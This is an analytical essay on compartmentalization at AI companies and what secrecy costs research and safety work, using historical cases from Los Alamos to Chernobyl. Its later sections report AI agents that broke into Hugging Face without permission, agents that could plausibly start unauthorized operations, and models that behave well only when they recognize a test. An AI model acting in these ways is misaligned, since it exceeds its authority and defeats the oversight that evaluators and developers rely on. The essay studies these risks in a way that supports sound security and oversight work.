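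That campaign was not about technology, but someone could use the same threat to get a password from an employee. No interview about her loyalty would predict whether she would give it up, because she may be entirely loyal until she gets a phone call threatening her.

However, the pressure depends on where an employee's family lives, not on her citizenship. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai is much more exposed to it than a Chinese citizen whose close relatives have all moved to California. Asking about family therefore measures the risk better than checking nationality does. An employee is also more likely to report a threat if she knows she won't lose her job for doing so.

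A nationality rule is easiest to defend for a very small number of posts. Suppose 50 people can move the weights, five of them are Chinese citizens, and the risks are the same as in the earlier example. Reassigning those five would again remove about half of the expected spies, but the company would not lose 500 people. A review of family ties might work even better because it would also cover the other 45.

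## What compartments protect, and what they cost research

Vetting will sometimes let a spy through, and an honest employee can be careless or give in to a threat. Compartments limit the damage by keeping each person away from most of what the company knows. But they also stop colleagues from sharing information, which research depends on heavily. The best evidence on how much this hinders research comes from classified programs, which have used compartments since the 1940s.

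### Five levels of protection for insights

In their RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the main defense for algorithmic insights because insights are too scattered to lock away like model weights. A company can still limit how many people know each method and make sure few of them know the others.

They list 44 ways to steal an insight, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier study of model weights and six are new. Five of the new ones involve watching, overhearing or talking to people, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing out a researcher at a conference. The experts they consulted thought even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees or exposed passwords.

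The framework has five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. A company also has to protect its weights at a suitable level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixes of data.

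| Level | How the company divides information | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an attacker in her account can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No compartments | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files | Every team's insights |
| ISL2 | Managers share research only with teams that need it | Her manager asks, and the other team's leader sends a summary | Her team's material and the summary |
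| ISL3 | Compartments with code names, access lists and monitoring | Someone in the other compartment writes a summary without the recipe, and the system logs the transfer | The same, but unusual requests for more set off an alert |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark that can trace a leak to her | The same, even if the attacker controls all her team's servers |
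| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | An administrative office passes on her request, and two people bring the summary on a removable drive | The same, with no network link to any other compartment |

Dr. Chen gets roughly the same summary from ISL2 upward, but it takes longer to arrive. She also loses the chance she had at ISL1 to read the full recipe, where she might notice a detail she would never have thought to ask about.

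Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the restrictions to become noticeable at ISL3, which bans personal devices and removable drives for AI research and controls copying and screenshots. ISL4 also bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, limits remote work to approved locations and requires staff to report relationships. At ISL5, all work on the protected insights happens at secure sites, and some staff may have to live there. Nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. The researchers single out this last rule as a problem for AI companies, because their research often combines ideas from several areas.

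Delays do the most harm when one question leads to another. Suppose an answer from another compartment takes three working days. A researcher with ten unrelated questions can send them together and wait three days. If each question depends on the previous answer, she waits thirty working days, or six weeks.

The 20 experts in the study agreed that protecting insights requires compartments, but disagreed about shielded and soundproof rooms. Most of those from intelligence agencies considered such rooms essential against a state, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money. As in RAND's earlier study, the experts also argued about strong security measures, although both sides accepted that these would hurt productivity and that the threat was real.

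Only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research, and most were security specialists. They were well placed to judge what would stop a spy, but less able to judge the harm to research.

### One hundred researchers

Counting the pairs of people who can talk freely gives a rough estimate of the loss. A laboratory with 100 researchers has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. If it divides them into five closed groups of 20, each group has 190 pairs, so 950 remain, or 19 percent. But a spy in one group then sees about a fifth of the laboratory's secrets instead of all of them.

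| Closed groups | Pairs that can still talk | Share of all pairs | Share of secrets one spy sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 100 | 4,950 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 groups of 50 | 2,450 | 49% | 50% |
| 5 groups of 20 | 950 | 19% | 20% |
| 10 groups of 10 | 450 | 9% | 10% |

With groups of equal size, compartments always reduce what a spy can see and the number of possible conversations by similar proportions. Cutting what a spy can see to a tenth, for example, also cuts the possible conversations to about a tenth. That would be a very bad trade-off if every conversation were equally useful.

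But most people mainly need to talk to their own team. Suppose 80 percent of useful conversations happen within teams of 20. A company that builds its compartments around those teams keeps those conversations and still hides 80 percent of its secrets from a spy. Random groups of the same size would give the same protection but keep only about 19 percent of useful conversations.

Conversations between groups may be worth more than conversations within them, because each side is more likely to know something the other doesn't. The company could restore some of them by letting the five group leaders talk to each other about everything. The ten pairs of leaders would then have to share what 4,000 pairs of researchers could have discussed without compartments. If the spy is equally likely to be any of the 100 researchers, the average share of secrets she sees rises only from 20 to 24 percent.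 But a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit a leader, who could give it all the secrets.

### The open laboratory inside the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, wanted each person to know everything they needed for their job and nothing else. He believed this also made people more efficient by keeping their attention on their own work. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tens of thousands of people worked to produce enriched uranium, most without knowing it was for a bomb. This secrecy also created a serious danger at the site.

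Groves accepted freer discussion at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a regular colloquium where scientists heard about problems from across the laboratory. Groves disliked the colloquium, but he could isolate the whole site, censor its mail and restrict travel, which in effect made Los Alamos one large compartment.

In the summer of 1944, the laboratory learned that its planned design for a plutonium bomb would not work. It reorganized within weeks around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. The openness probably helped, though nobody can say how much longer a divided laboratory would have taken.

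The physicist Richard Feynman later gave a rare before-and-after comparison. A group of technicians running calculations on punch-card machines finished three problems in nine months without knowing what the work was for. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. They also found better methods during that time, but Feynman thought this was because they finally understood the work. This is one man's story about one group, though it fits the common experience that people solve problems better when they know the purpose.

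The drawback was that spies could learn a lot. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist from Harvard, had separately told the Soviets about implosion. The Soviets could check one account against the other, and their first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

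Stricter compartments inside Los Alamos would probably have reduced the loss of secrets but not prevented it. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion and Hall on experiments with it, so both men needed to know the most valuable secret. Stricter compartments could have kept Fuchs from learning about parts of the bomb he didn't work on.

Compartments limited what Fuchs learned during his earlier work in New York. He helped with the theory behind one of the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, under tighter rules than at Los Alamos. His courier, Harry Gold, later recalled that Fuchs thought the plant might be in Georgia or Alabama. David Greenglass, an army machinist who spied at Los Alamos but wasn't one of its scientists, could provide only rough sketches and descriptions. He gave the Soviets less than Fuchs did partly because of compartments, but also because he understood much less physics.

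Compartments are weakest against people whose jobs give them access to many of them. George Koval, a Soviet agent, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, which took him into many parts of the site. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira also had broad access, and the people who maintain an AI company's training computers may have it too.

### Closed teams that built aircraft

Some secret teams have worked very fast. Lockheed's Skunk Works, a small design group under the engineer Kelly Johnson, built the XP-80, a prototype American jet fighter, in 143 days in 1943. Its U-2 spy plane first flew about eight months after the government approved the project. Johnson involved as few people as he could and had his designers work close to the people building the aircraft.

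Lockheed's Skunk Works was secret and fast partly for the same reason, which is that a small team is easier to guard and to coordinate. The people inside could talk to each other freely. Its record shows that closed teams can be fast, but it doesn't show that closing a team makes it faster. Johnson also picked excellent engineers and kept outside reporting to a minimum, and people remember his successes better than the secret projects that failed.

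The stealth aircraft that Lockheed later built also drew on work done in the open. Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, describes how Northrop engineers began in the late 1960s with translated Soviet journals, in which the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had explained how edges scatter radar waves. Their work applying this theory to aircraft was unclassified, and the Air Force made it available to Lockheed, a competitor. The government did not close the field until 1977, when both companies could already use the theory.

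The story supports both sides of the argument about secrecy. Sharing early research helped two American companies, but a Soviet publication had given the idea to the United States, the Soviet Union's main rival. The Soviet military had shown no interest in applying the idea to aircraft. A laboratory that publishes a method because it seems unimportant may be making the same mistake.

The Los Angeles Times' *Led to Sticker Shock* reported in 1989 that many small subcontractors making parts for the B-2 stealth bomber didn't know which aircraft the parts were for. This secrecy probably interfered little with the work, since a machinist can make a bracket from a drawing without knowing where it goes. Compartments interfere more when nobody can write down in advance exactly what one team needs from another. An AI company could likewise hide a model's purpose from someone who tests cooling equipment,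 but it would have more trouble hiding the training data from someone trying to explain a strange result.

The A-12, a stealth attack plane for the US Navy, went much worse. In 1988, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop it for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. They had spent $3.88 billion and were about two years behind schedule when the Navy canceled the contract in January 1991.

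The companies argued that the government had withheld what it had learned from the B-2 and the F-117, an earlier stealth plane, about building stealth aircraft. Courts never decided whether this was true because, according to FindLaw's text of the Supreme Court's 2011 opinion, a full hearing would have exposed military secrets. Witnesses had already revealed some during two rounds of questioning, even though the government had cleared ten members of the companies' legal team to see stealth files. The Supreme Court left each side with the money it already had. The claim that compartments ruined the A-12 therefore remains plausible but unproven.

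Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) gives stronger evidence that secrecy hid the trouble. Investigators blamed excessive secrecy, along with overprotective Navy officials, a passive bureaucracy and overoptimistic contractors. Staff of the defense and Navy secretaries could not examine the A-12 project properly, and people passed on information orally instead of in writing. When Gary Christle, an independent cost analyst, saw the secret data in March 1990, he concluded within a day that the project was $1 billion over budget and a year late.

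But Christle's boss didn't take the warning seriously, and the program manager had already replaced another analyst's estimate with a lower one. More openness would have exposed the problems earlier, but somebody would still have had to act on them. Ben Rich, who led the Skunk Works after Johnson, defended secrecy for technology but objected to using it to hide mistakes or keep outsiders from checking the work.

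A Pentagon analyst told the magazine that the two companies also seemed unwilling to share useful technology because they were competing for a different fighter contract. Teams within an AI company compete for computing power and credit, and a manager who doesn't want to help another team may use need-to-know rules as an excuse.

### Facts that nobody put together

In intelligence work, people may not know which facts belong together until it is too late. Early in 2000, the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, and learned that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The agency didn't get them onto a watch list until late August 2001. On September 11, both men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

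The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report criticized the need-to-know rule for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The commissioners wanted agencies to share more by default. They had the advantage of hindsight, and need-to-know was not the only obstacle, since officials also misunderstood the legal limits on sharing. But their objection also applies to research, because a scientist often can't tell which of another team's results would help her until she has seen them.

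Wider sharing also led to leaks. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables, most of which had nothing to do with her job. She had access to them because the department had made them available on a military network with a very large number of users. The department cut the network's access to the cables after the leak.

The commission had suggested something between these extremes. Agencies would keep their own databases but let people in other agencies search them, with controls on who could open the results. An AI company could similarly let researchers search a catalog of projects and ask for the details. Dr. Chen would then know that a training recipe existed and that she could ask about it. A catalog is risky too, because a spy could use it to choose which team to target. The company might leave out its few most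 valuable projects or describe them vaguely.

### Two missing disks

A company that restricts its secrets must keep track of who has them, and its records can be wrong. In July 2004, Los Alamos reported that two disks of classified data had disappeared. Its director stopped all work except critical missions and essential functions. The energy secretary later extended the stoppage to work with such disks across the Energy Department, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004).

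Staff had recorded bar codes for the disks, but the disks had never existed, according to the Energy Department review reported in NNBW's *'Missing' disks at Los Alamos never existed*. The laboratory might have found this out quickly if two employees had not falsified an inventory sheet, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

The stoppage lasted seven months, though many people returned to normal work after one, and the work it disrupted eventually recovered. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) that the laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million and the government at up to $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate because the laboratory hadn't tracked the hours its staff spent on the stoppage.

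Not all of the money was wasted. GAO later reported that teams used the time to look for other problems and found more than 3,400 security and safety issues. But a laboratory can inspect for such problems without stopping most of its work.

Errors of this kind become common when a company tracks many items. If an AI laboratory keeps records on 10,000 restricted files and drives, and each year gets one record in a thousand wrong, it will have about ten false reports of missing material annually. If each report stops work for a day, the laboratory loses two working weeks a year, so it needs a way to check reports within hours. Restricting fewer items would also help.

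### Patents that the government locked away

The case histories don't show how much a typical project loses through secrecy. The best statistical evidence is in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022). During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in every 25 filed. The inventors could not publish or patent those inventions. In November 1945, the government lifted almost all the remaining orders at once.

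Because secrecy ended suddenly, an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years, but one from early 1945 only for months. The government had considered both important enough to hide, so comparing them avoids much of the bias in comparing secret inventions with ordinary ones. Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He compared the secret patents from each year with other patents from the same year and field, using citations from later patents to measure subsequent invention.

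For companies outside the government's main wartime research program, longer secrecy meant less follow-on work. Secret patents filed in 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive any citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for differences between years. The gap came mainly from citing patents filed three to four years after the originals, and it faded later. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that inventors eventually picked up the ideas again.

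He found no such effect for companies that belonged to the wartime program. They could ask for permission to share a secret invention with other trusted firms, especially military suppliers, so others may have been able to build on it. If so, the result supports compartments that let people pass information to approved colleagues. But the government was also a customer of these companies, which gave them a reason to continue the work even without a patent.

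Secrecy also changed what companies chose to work on. Those with a large share of secret applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting there. The effect was strongest among small companies and lasted until at least 1960. An AI researcher who can never show her work to anyone might similarly move to another topic or company. Gross also searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

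The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view, because words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books only after the government lifted the orders. But we can't tell from books whether foreign spies had already learned about the inventions, since spies' reports, like those Fuchs sent to Moscow, weren't published.

Gross also could not count follow-on inventions from before 1947, when the patent office began printing citations. The wartime secrecy orders cut inventors off from nearly everyone, while a researcher in a company compartment can still work with her team. The orders are therefore more like an AI company's decision to stop publishing than a decision to divide its own staff.

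### The visible and hidden bill

In 1994, the Joint Security Commission, which reviewed security for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, tried to find out what secrecy costs. The cost chapter of its report, which FAS hosts online as *Understanding Security Costs*, gives direct security spending as a share of a program's operating costs. The last column applies those shares to a hypothetical AI laboratory that spends $10 billion a year.

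| Type of program | Direct security costs | For a $10 billion laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5% to 1% | $50 million to $100 million |
| Classified, but publicly acknowledged | 1% to 3% | $100 million to $300 million |
| Secret even in its existence | 3% to 10% | $300 million to $1 billion |

One manager of a highly restricted program estimated that security could take as much as 40 percent of operating costs. Such percentages may be too high for AI companies. The commission found that security staff accounted for 60 to 80 percent of what contractors billed for security. An AI laboratory spends far more on computers than a defense contractor of the 1990s did, so security staff would probably take a smaller share of its budget.

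The commission thought the hidden costs might be much larger than the visible ones. One contractor wanted to move 170 employees to a project for the Defense Intelligence Agency. All of them already held clearances, but the agency insisted on reviewing each one again, and after six months it had processed only 32. If the other 138 could do nothing useful during those six months, the contractor lost 69 person-years of work. They probably had other tasks, so the real loss was smaller, but none of it would have appeared as a security expense.

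An AI company could make the same mistake when it adds up the cost of compartments. If compartments slowed all research at a $10 billion-a-year laboratory by a tenth, it would lose about $1 billion of work a year, as much as the highest direct cost in the table. Before introducing them, the company could measure how often people ask other teams for help and how long they wait for an answer, then measure both again six months later.

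### Tents and closed buildings

AI companies have already started to divide their staff. OpenAI has "tented spaces" and similar limits on sharing information. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that people working on the model later called o1 had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared office areas. Constantin adds that OpenAI now keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

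Meta's closed building for its Superintelligence Lab is closer to the Los Alamos approach of putting one barrier around a whole research group. It keeps out the rest of a very large company and barely hinders conversation inside the lab. But it would not limit what a spy working there could learn, unless Meta has further divisions inside that it hasn't made public.

In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the company told people about each of its "compute multipliers", methods that get more out of the same computing power, only if they needed to know. He said that very few people could leak all of them, while more people could leak one. In March 2025, he said that some such secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of a few lines of code. Both remarks fit RAND's view of insights, although an executive's description can't show how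 well the company follows its own rule.

These arrangements resemble ISL2 and parts of ISL3. To fully meet ISL3, a company would also need formal access lists, separate confidentiality agreements and software that monitors what moves between compartments. It would have to apply the same limits to its chat system, because restricting who attends a meeting achieves little if attendees then summarize it in a channel that hundreds of colleagues can read.

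Leaders' meetings, like those in the room where OpenAI found the hidden recorder, are another weak point because leaders discuss every team's secrets there. A spy who could listen to the leaders of all five groups in the earlier example would not need to join any group. Companies may therefore gain more from protecting a few such rooms than from further separating two research teams.

AI assistants can leak information between compartments even when every employee follows the rules. Fortune (2026) describes how an intelligence agency's assistant, if trained on secret files, could reveal them to an analyst without permission to read them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier AI companies worry about similar leaks from coding assistants with access to most of a company's code. A researcher might ask for help with a slow program and receive another team's secret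 method without realizing it was secret.

A company can reduce this risk by keeping its most sensitive methods out of the assistant's training data and having the assistant look up documents as needed, using the permissions of the person who asked. AI agents that do research on their own would still pose a risk if they could read every team's results, as would a person with access to every compartment. The company could run a separate copy of the agent inside each compartment and erase its memory before using it elsewhere. The copies wouldn't discuss their work socially, as human researchers might, but they would miss connections between teams, just as divided human researchers do.

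## What secrecy does to safety work

Security measures slow safety research, as they do any research, but they can also leave a known danger in place. Those who understand the danger may not realize that others are exposed to it, and so never warn them, while the people exposed may not know enough to ask. At an AI company this can happen in several ways. A safety researcher may be unable to use a model's weights or find out how the company trained it. The company may give outside testers no access to its models, or too little to find much. It may discover a hazard that its competitors also face and never tell them. An employee who sees a problem may have no way to warn anyone who can fix it.

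### How strict security helps

Strict security also makes some safety problems easier to manage. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can correct or switch off its own copies of a model, but not stolen ones. Preventing theft also protects a careful developer's lead, which could give it time for testing.

Strict security may also contain the model itself. A misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, can misuse its access as an employee can. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US government's definition of an insider threat requires authorized access and harm, but not intent to harm. A model can therefore meet the definition whatever we think about its intentions. Yet most government insider programs cover only people, so an agency may monitor a new analyst closely and have no equivalent process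 for an AI agent with the same access.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. That goes too far, because a foreign intelligence service can't bribe a model or threaten its parents, and a company can test a model thousands of times before giving it any access. But every copy of a model may share the same flaw, whereas most human insiders act alone. Much of the evidence of misbehavior comes from artificial tests, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that models may behave differently in ordinary use.

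For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started running a small operation without permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months. Barriers between networks hinder agents as well as spies, so safety researchers may want strict security even if it makes their own work harder.

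### Green water at Oak Ridge

In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman described the danger that wartime secrecy created at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. The plant kept getting its measurements of enriched uranium wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to visit from Los Alamos to see why. The army at first refused, because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a tank of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would.

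The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and knew that the plant would never hold that much purified material. It did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next, and that slow neutrons split uranium much more effectively. A chain reaction in water needs only about a hundredth as much uranium, by Feynman's rough figure. Such a reaction could kill people nearby with radiation, though it would not destroy a city.

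Scientists at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium the plant could safely keep together, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. There he found large stores of boxes in two rooms that shared a wall. Someone checking only one room would have missed the danger, because neutrons can pass through a wall. The plant could fix the problem simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes farther apart.

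In a memoir passage reposted in *Saturday Snippet* (2020), Feynman recalls that a colonel wanted him to give a plant's staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them. He added that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety, an argument Oppenheimer had given him in advance. The colonel thought about it for five minutes, and Feynman then told the staff all about neutrons.

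The explanation mattered because nobody can write a rule for every way of arranging boxes. A worker who knows why the boxes have to stay apart can notice a new danger, such as more boxes stored behind a wall. The army revealed little by allowing the explanation, since the staff learned how to avoid an accident but not how to build a bomb.

Feynman told this story himself, decades later, and it makes him look good. We also can't know how likely an accident was. The explanation didn't remove the danger permanently either. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation. But the wartime case is a clear example of compartmentalization hiding a hazard from both groups, because the people moving the tanks had never heard of slow neutrons and the scientists who could have explained the danger had not seen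 the tanks.

### Chernobyl's control rods

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a more complicated account of the cause than the common one, which is that the Soviet state hid a design flaw from the plant's operators.

Operators slow a reactor by lowering control rods, which absorb neutrons, into it. At Chernobyl, most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the reactor with 1.25 meters of water below it. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction in the lower part of the reactor. The rods took 18 seconds to go in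 fully.

Engineers discovered the flaw in late 1983 while starting up two reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The chief designer's organization told all plants with this type of reactor that it would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never did, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, published on the Chernobyl plant's website, confirms that the institutes that designed the reactor had considered the flaw and its possible consequences.

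The plants received a warning, but nobody followed it up or made sure that the operators understood it. The operators thought the rule about keeping the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor was meant to keep the power evenly spread. They did not know that breaking it also made the reactor unstable. They were in much the same position as the Oak Ridge workers would have been in if Feynman had obeyed the colonel.

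Information about accidents also spread poorly. A 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor had pointed to serious weaknesses in the design, but Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused it. The IAEA's advisers blamed poor communication between the organizations that ran the plants, and the Soviet habit of keeping accidents secret probably made the problem worse.

Secrecy then misled the outside experts. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists blamed the operators for breaking rules and did not mention the flaw in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and largely repeated it in their first report. Soviet experts acknowledged the flaw in 1987, and the advisers' 1992 review concluded that some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. The advisers still thought the operators had acted badly, for example by changing a test procedure on the spot,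 but they now attributed the accident much more to the reactor's design.

More openness might not have prevented the Chernobyl accident. Soviet engineers had already proposed many of the necessary changes, including longer absorbing sections on the control rods and a faster emergency system, but the regulator was too weak to insist on them. The much more open American industry also failed to pass on a warning. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. An engineer at the company that made the reactor warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might misread the same fault and turn down the emergency cooling. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made that mistake in 1979.

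### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy has run reactors in submarines and ships since the 1950s and keeps much of the technology classified. By its own count, it has operated them for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. But the reactor did shut down on the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Flooding was probably the cause, but without the reactor the crew lacked the power to drive the submarine to the surface. In 2014, the Navy also expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on exams at a training reactor. Even so, the Navy's record is much better than we would expect if secrecy led to accidents.

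Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the U.S. Navy's nuclear propulsion program for about three decades, insisted that operators study reactor physics before they trained on a working reactor. Captains reported problems directly to his office, so a fault on one submarine could lead to changes on all of them. A separate board examined each crew and could stop it from operating its reactor. Civilian nuclear regulators with clearances reviewed the designs. In 1991, GAO told Congress that it had found no significant deficiencies at the program's sites.

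| Case | Did the people handling the hazard understand it? | Did a warning reach someone who could act? | Could independent reviewers force a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, before Segrè's visit | No | No | No |
| Chernobyl | Only in part | Yes, but the designers did not follow it up | No, the regulator was too weak |
| US Navy | Yes, after long training | Yes, captains reported to headquarters | Yes, examiners could stop a crew |

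The Navy kept its reactors as secret as the Soviet Union kept its own, and probably more so. But it restricted access to the program as a whole and made sure that information about hazards circulated freely within it. It also gave some people outside the chain of command enough access to check the work and the power to stop it.

The Navy's record shows that a secret program can be safe, but we can't tell how much each of Rickover's rules contributed, because it also had generous funding, a choice of talented recruits and no need to sell electricity. An AI company would also find those rules harder to copy, because physicists understood chain reactions in the 1950s far better than anyone understands a frontier model today.

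### What researchers can learn from outside the enclave

How much restricting access to a model hinders safety work depends on what the researcher needs from the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three kinds. With black-box access, a tester can send the model prompts and read its replies, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) and the ability to train the model further.

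The table applies these categories to the SL5 Standard, in which only Weight Enclaves hold the protected model.

| Safety work | Access needed | Where it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons | Black-box, ideally to a version that doesn't refuse | Anywhere on the air-gapped network |
| Telling a refusal from a real lack of ability | Black-box, with the model's reasoning | Anywhere on the air-gapped network |
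| Measuring how close the model came to a different answer | Grey-box | Air-gapped network, if the enclave sends out the probabilities |
| Finding out what the model could do after more training | White-box | Inside an enclave |
| Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers | White-box | Inside an enclave |

Testers can do a lot with black-box access, but they may miss rare behavior. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of 10,000 conversations. A team that can run 1,000 conversations before release has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. With 30,000 conversations, the chance rises to about 95 percent.

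If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, more conversations with it won't reveal the problem. Apollo Research, which published *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argued in May 2026 that evaluators need white-box access for this reason. Looking inside the model may show that it has noticed the test. Interpretability is a young science, so this access improves testers' chances of spotting the problem but doesn't guarantee that they will.

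Thiergart and colleagues propose banning interactive coding in the enclaves. This could slow interpretability research badly, because researchers often choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last. Someone who runs 20 quick experiments a day can finish 200 in two weeks. If testing and signing her code takes half a day for each experiment, the same 200 take 20 weeks.

She can't easily send the data out to study elsewhere either. Suppose a model has 100 layers and computes 16,000 numbers in each layer for every token, at two bytes per number. That is 3.2 megabytes per token. If the enclave's outbound limit is 100 kilobits per second, sending the activations for one token takes more than four minutes. Sending them for a 1,000-token conversation takes about three days, compared with a third of a second for the conversation's text.

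A company could reduce the delay by approving a set of interpretability tools once and letting researchers change the inputs freely. The tools would have to be fairly rigid, because flexible ones could also help a thief. Researchers could also develop their methods on less sensitive models and bring only finished code into the enclave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so outsiders can do white-box research on quite capable models without anyone's permission. But if a new behavior first appears in the most capable protected model, researchers have to study it there.

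### How outside evaluators got access

Outside evaluators have usually had limited access to AI models. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access to a model's internals, training data and source code was highly limited, and that developers decided who got it.

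Evaluators got deeper access in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes METR's assessment of four companies as the first systematic study of how they use unreleased models internally. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, investigate on its premises. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

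| | Four companies, February to March 2026 | OpenAI, July to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR received | Use of the best internal models, with unedited reasoning, and confidential information about monitoring | About 1,300 records of agents' work, more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and talks with nine researchers |
| Limits on the work | Any company could withdraw without the public finding out | OpenAI set the dates, and questions about its safeguards were out of scope |
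| Control over publication | Companies could remove their own confidential information but not veto the report | OpenAI could remove any confidential information |

In both cases, METR stated whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. This helps readers judge the findings, but they have to trust METR's view of what is important. METR also acknowledged that it was under pressure, because it depends on good relationships with the companies and didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. It said that it left some unflattering claims out of the four-company report because it considered them neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

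More access improved the investigation at OpenAI. The company had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, for six days in total. The investigators began with about 285 records of agents' work and finished with about 1,300. They learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent. If they had stopped after two days, their published account would have been less accurate.

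The outside researchers never got to use the main model involved in the incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterward, and the company's own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking up a model that had just helped break into another company was sensible, but researchers often need to rerun a model under slightly different conditions to find out why it misbehaved. A secure facility where approved people could do this would keep the model contained and allow the research.

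### Hazards that competitors share

The companies train similar models by similar methods, so a problem at one may soon appear at another. Suppose each of four companies has a 20 percent chance per year of discovering a flaw common to all their models. If they tell each other what they find, each company's chance of learning about the flaw that year rises from 20 to 59 percent.

In a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Casper and Mindermann argue that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. That exception could be large, because a company that explains how it stopped a model from deceiving its testers may also reveal how it trains its models. Companies can still share information about hazards through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic,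 Google and Microsoft. The forum operates under a voluntary information-sharing agreement, according to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026). The public can't easily tell how much useful information the companies share this way.

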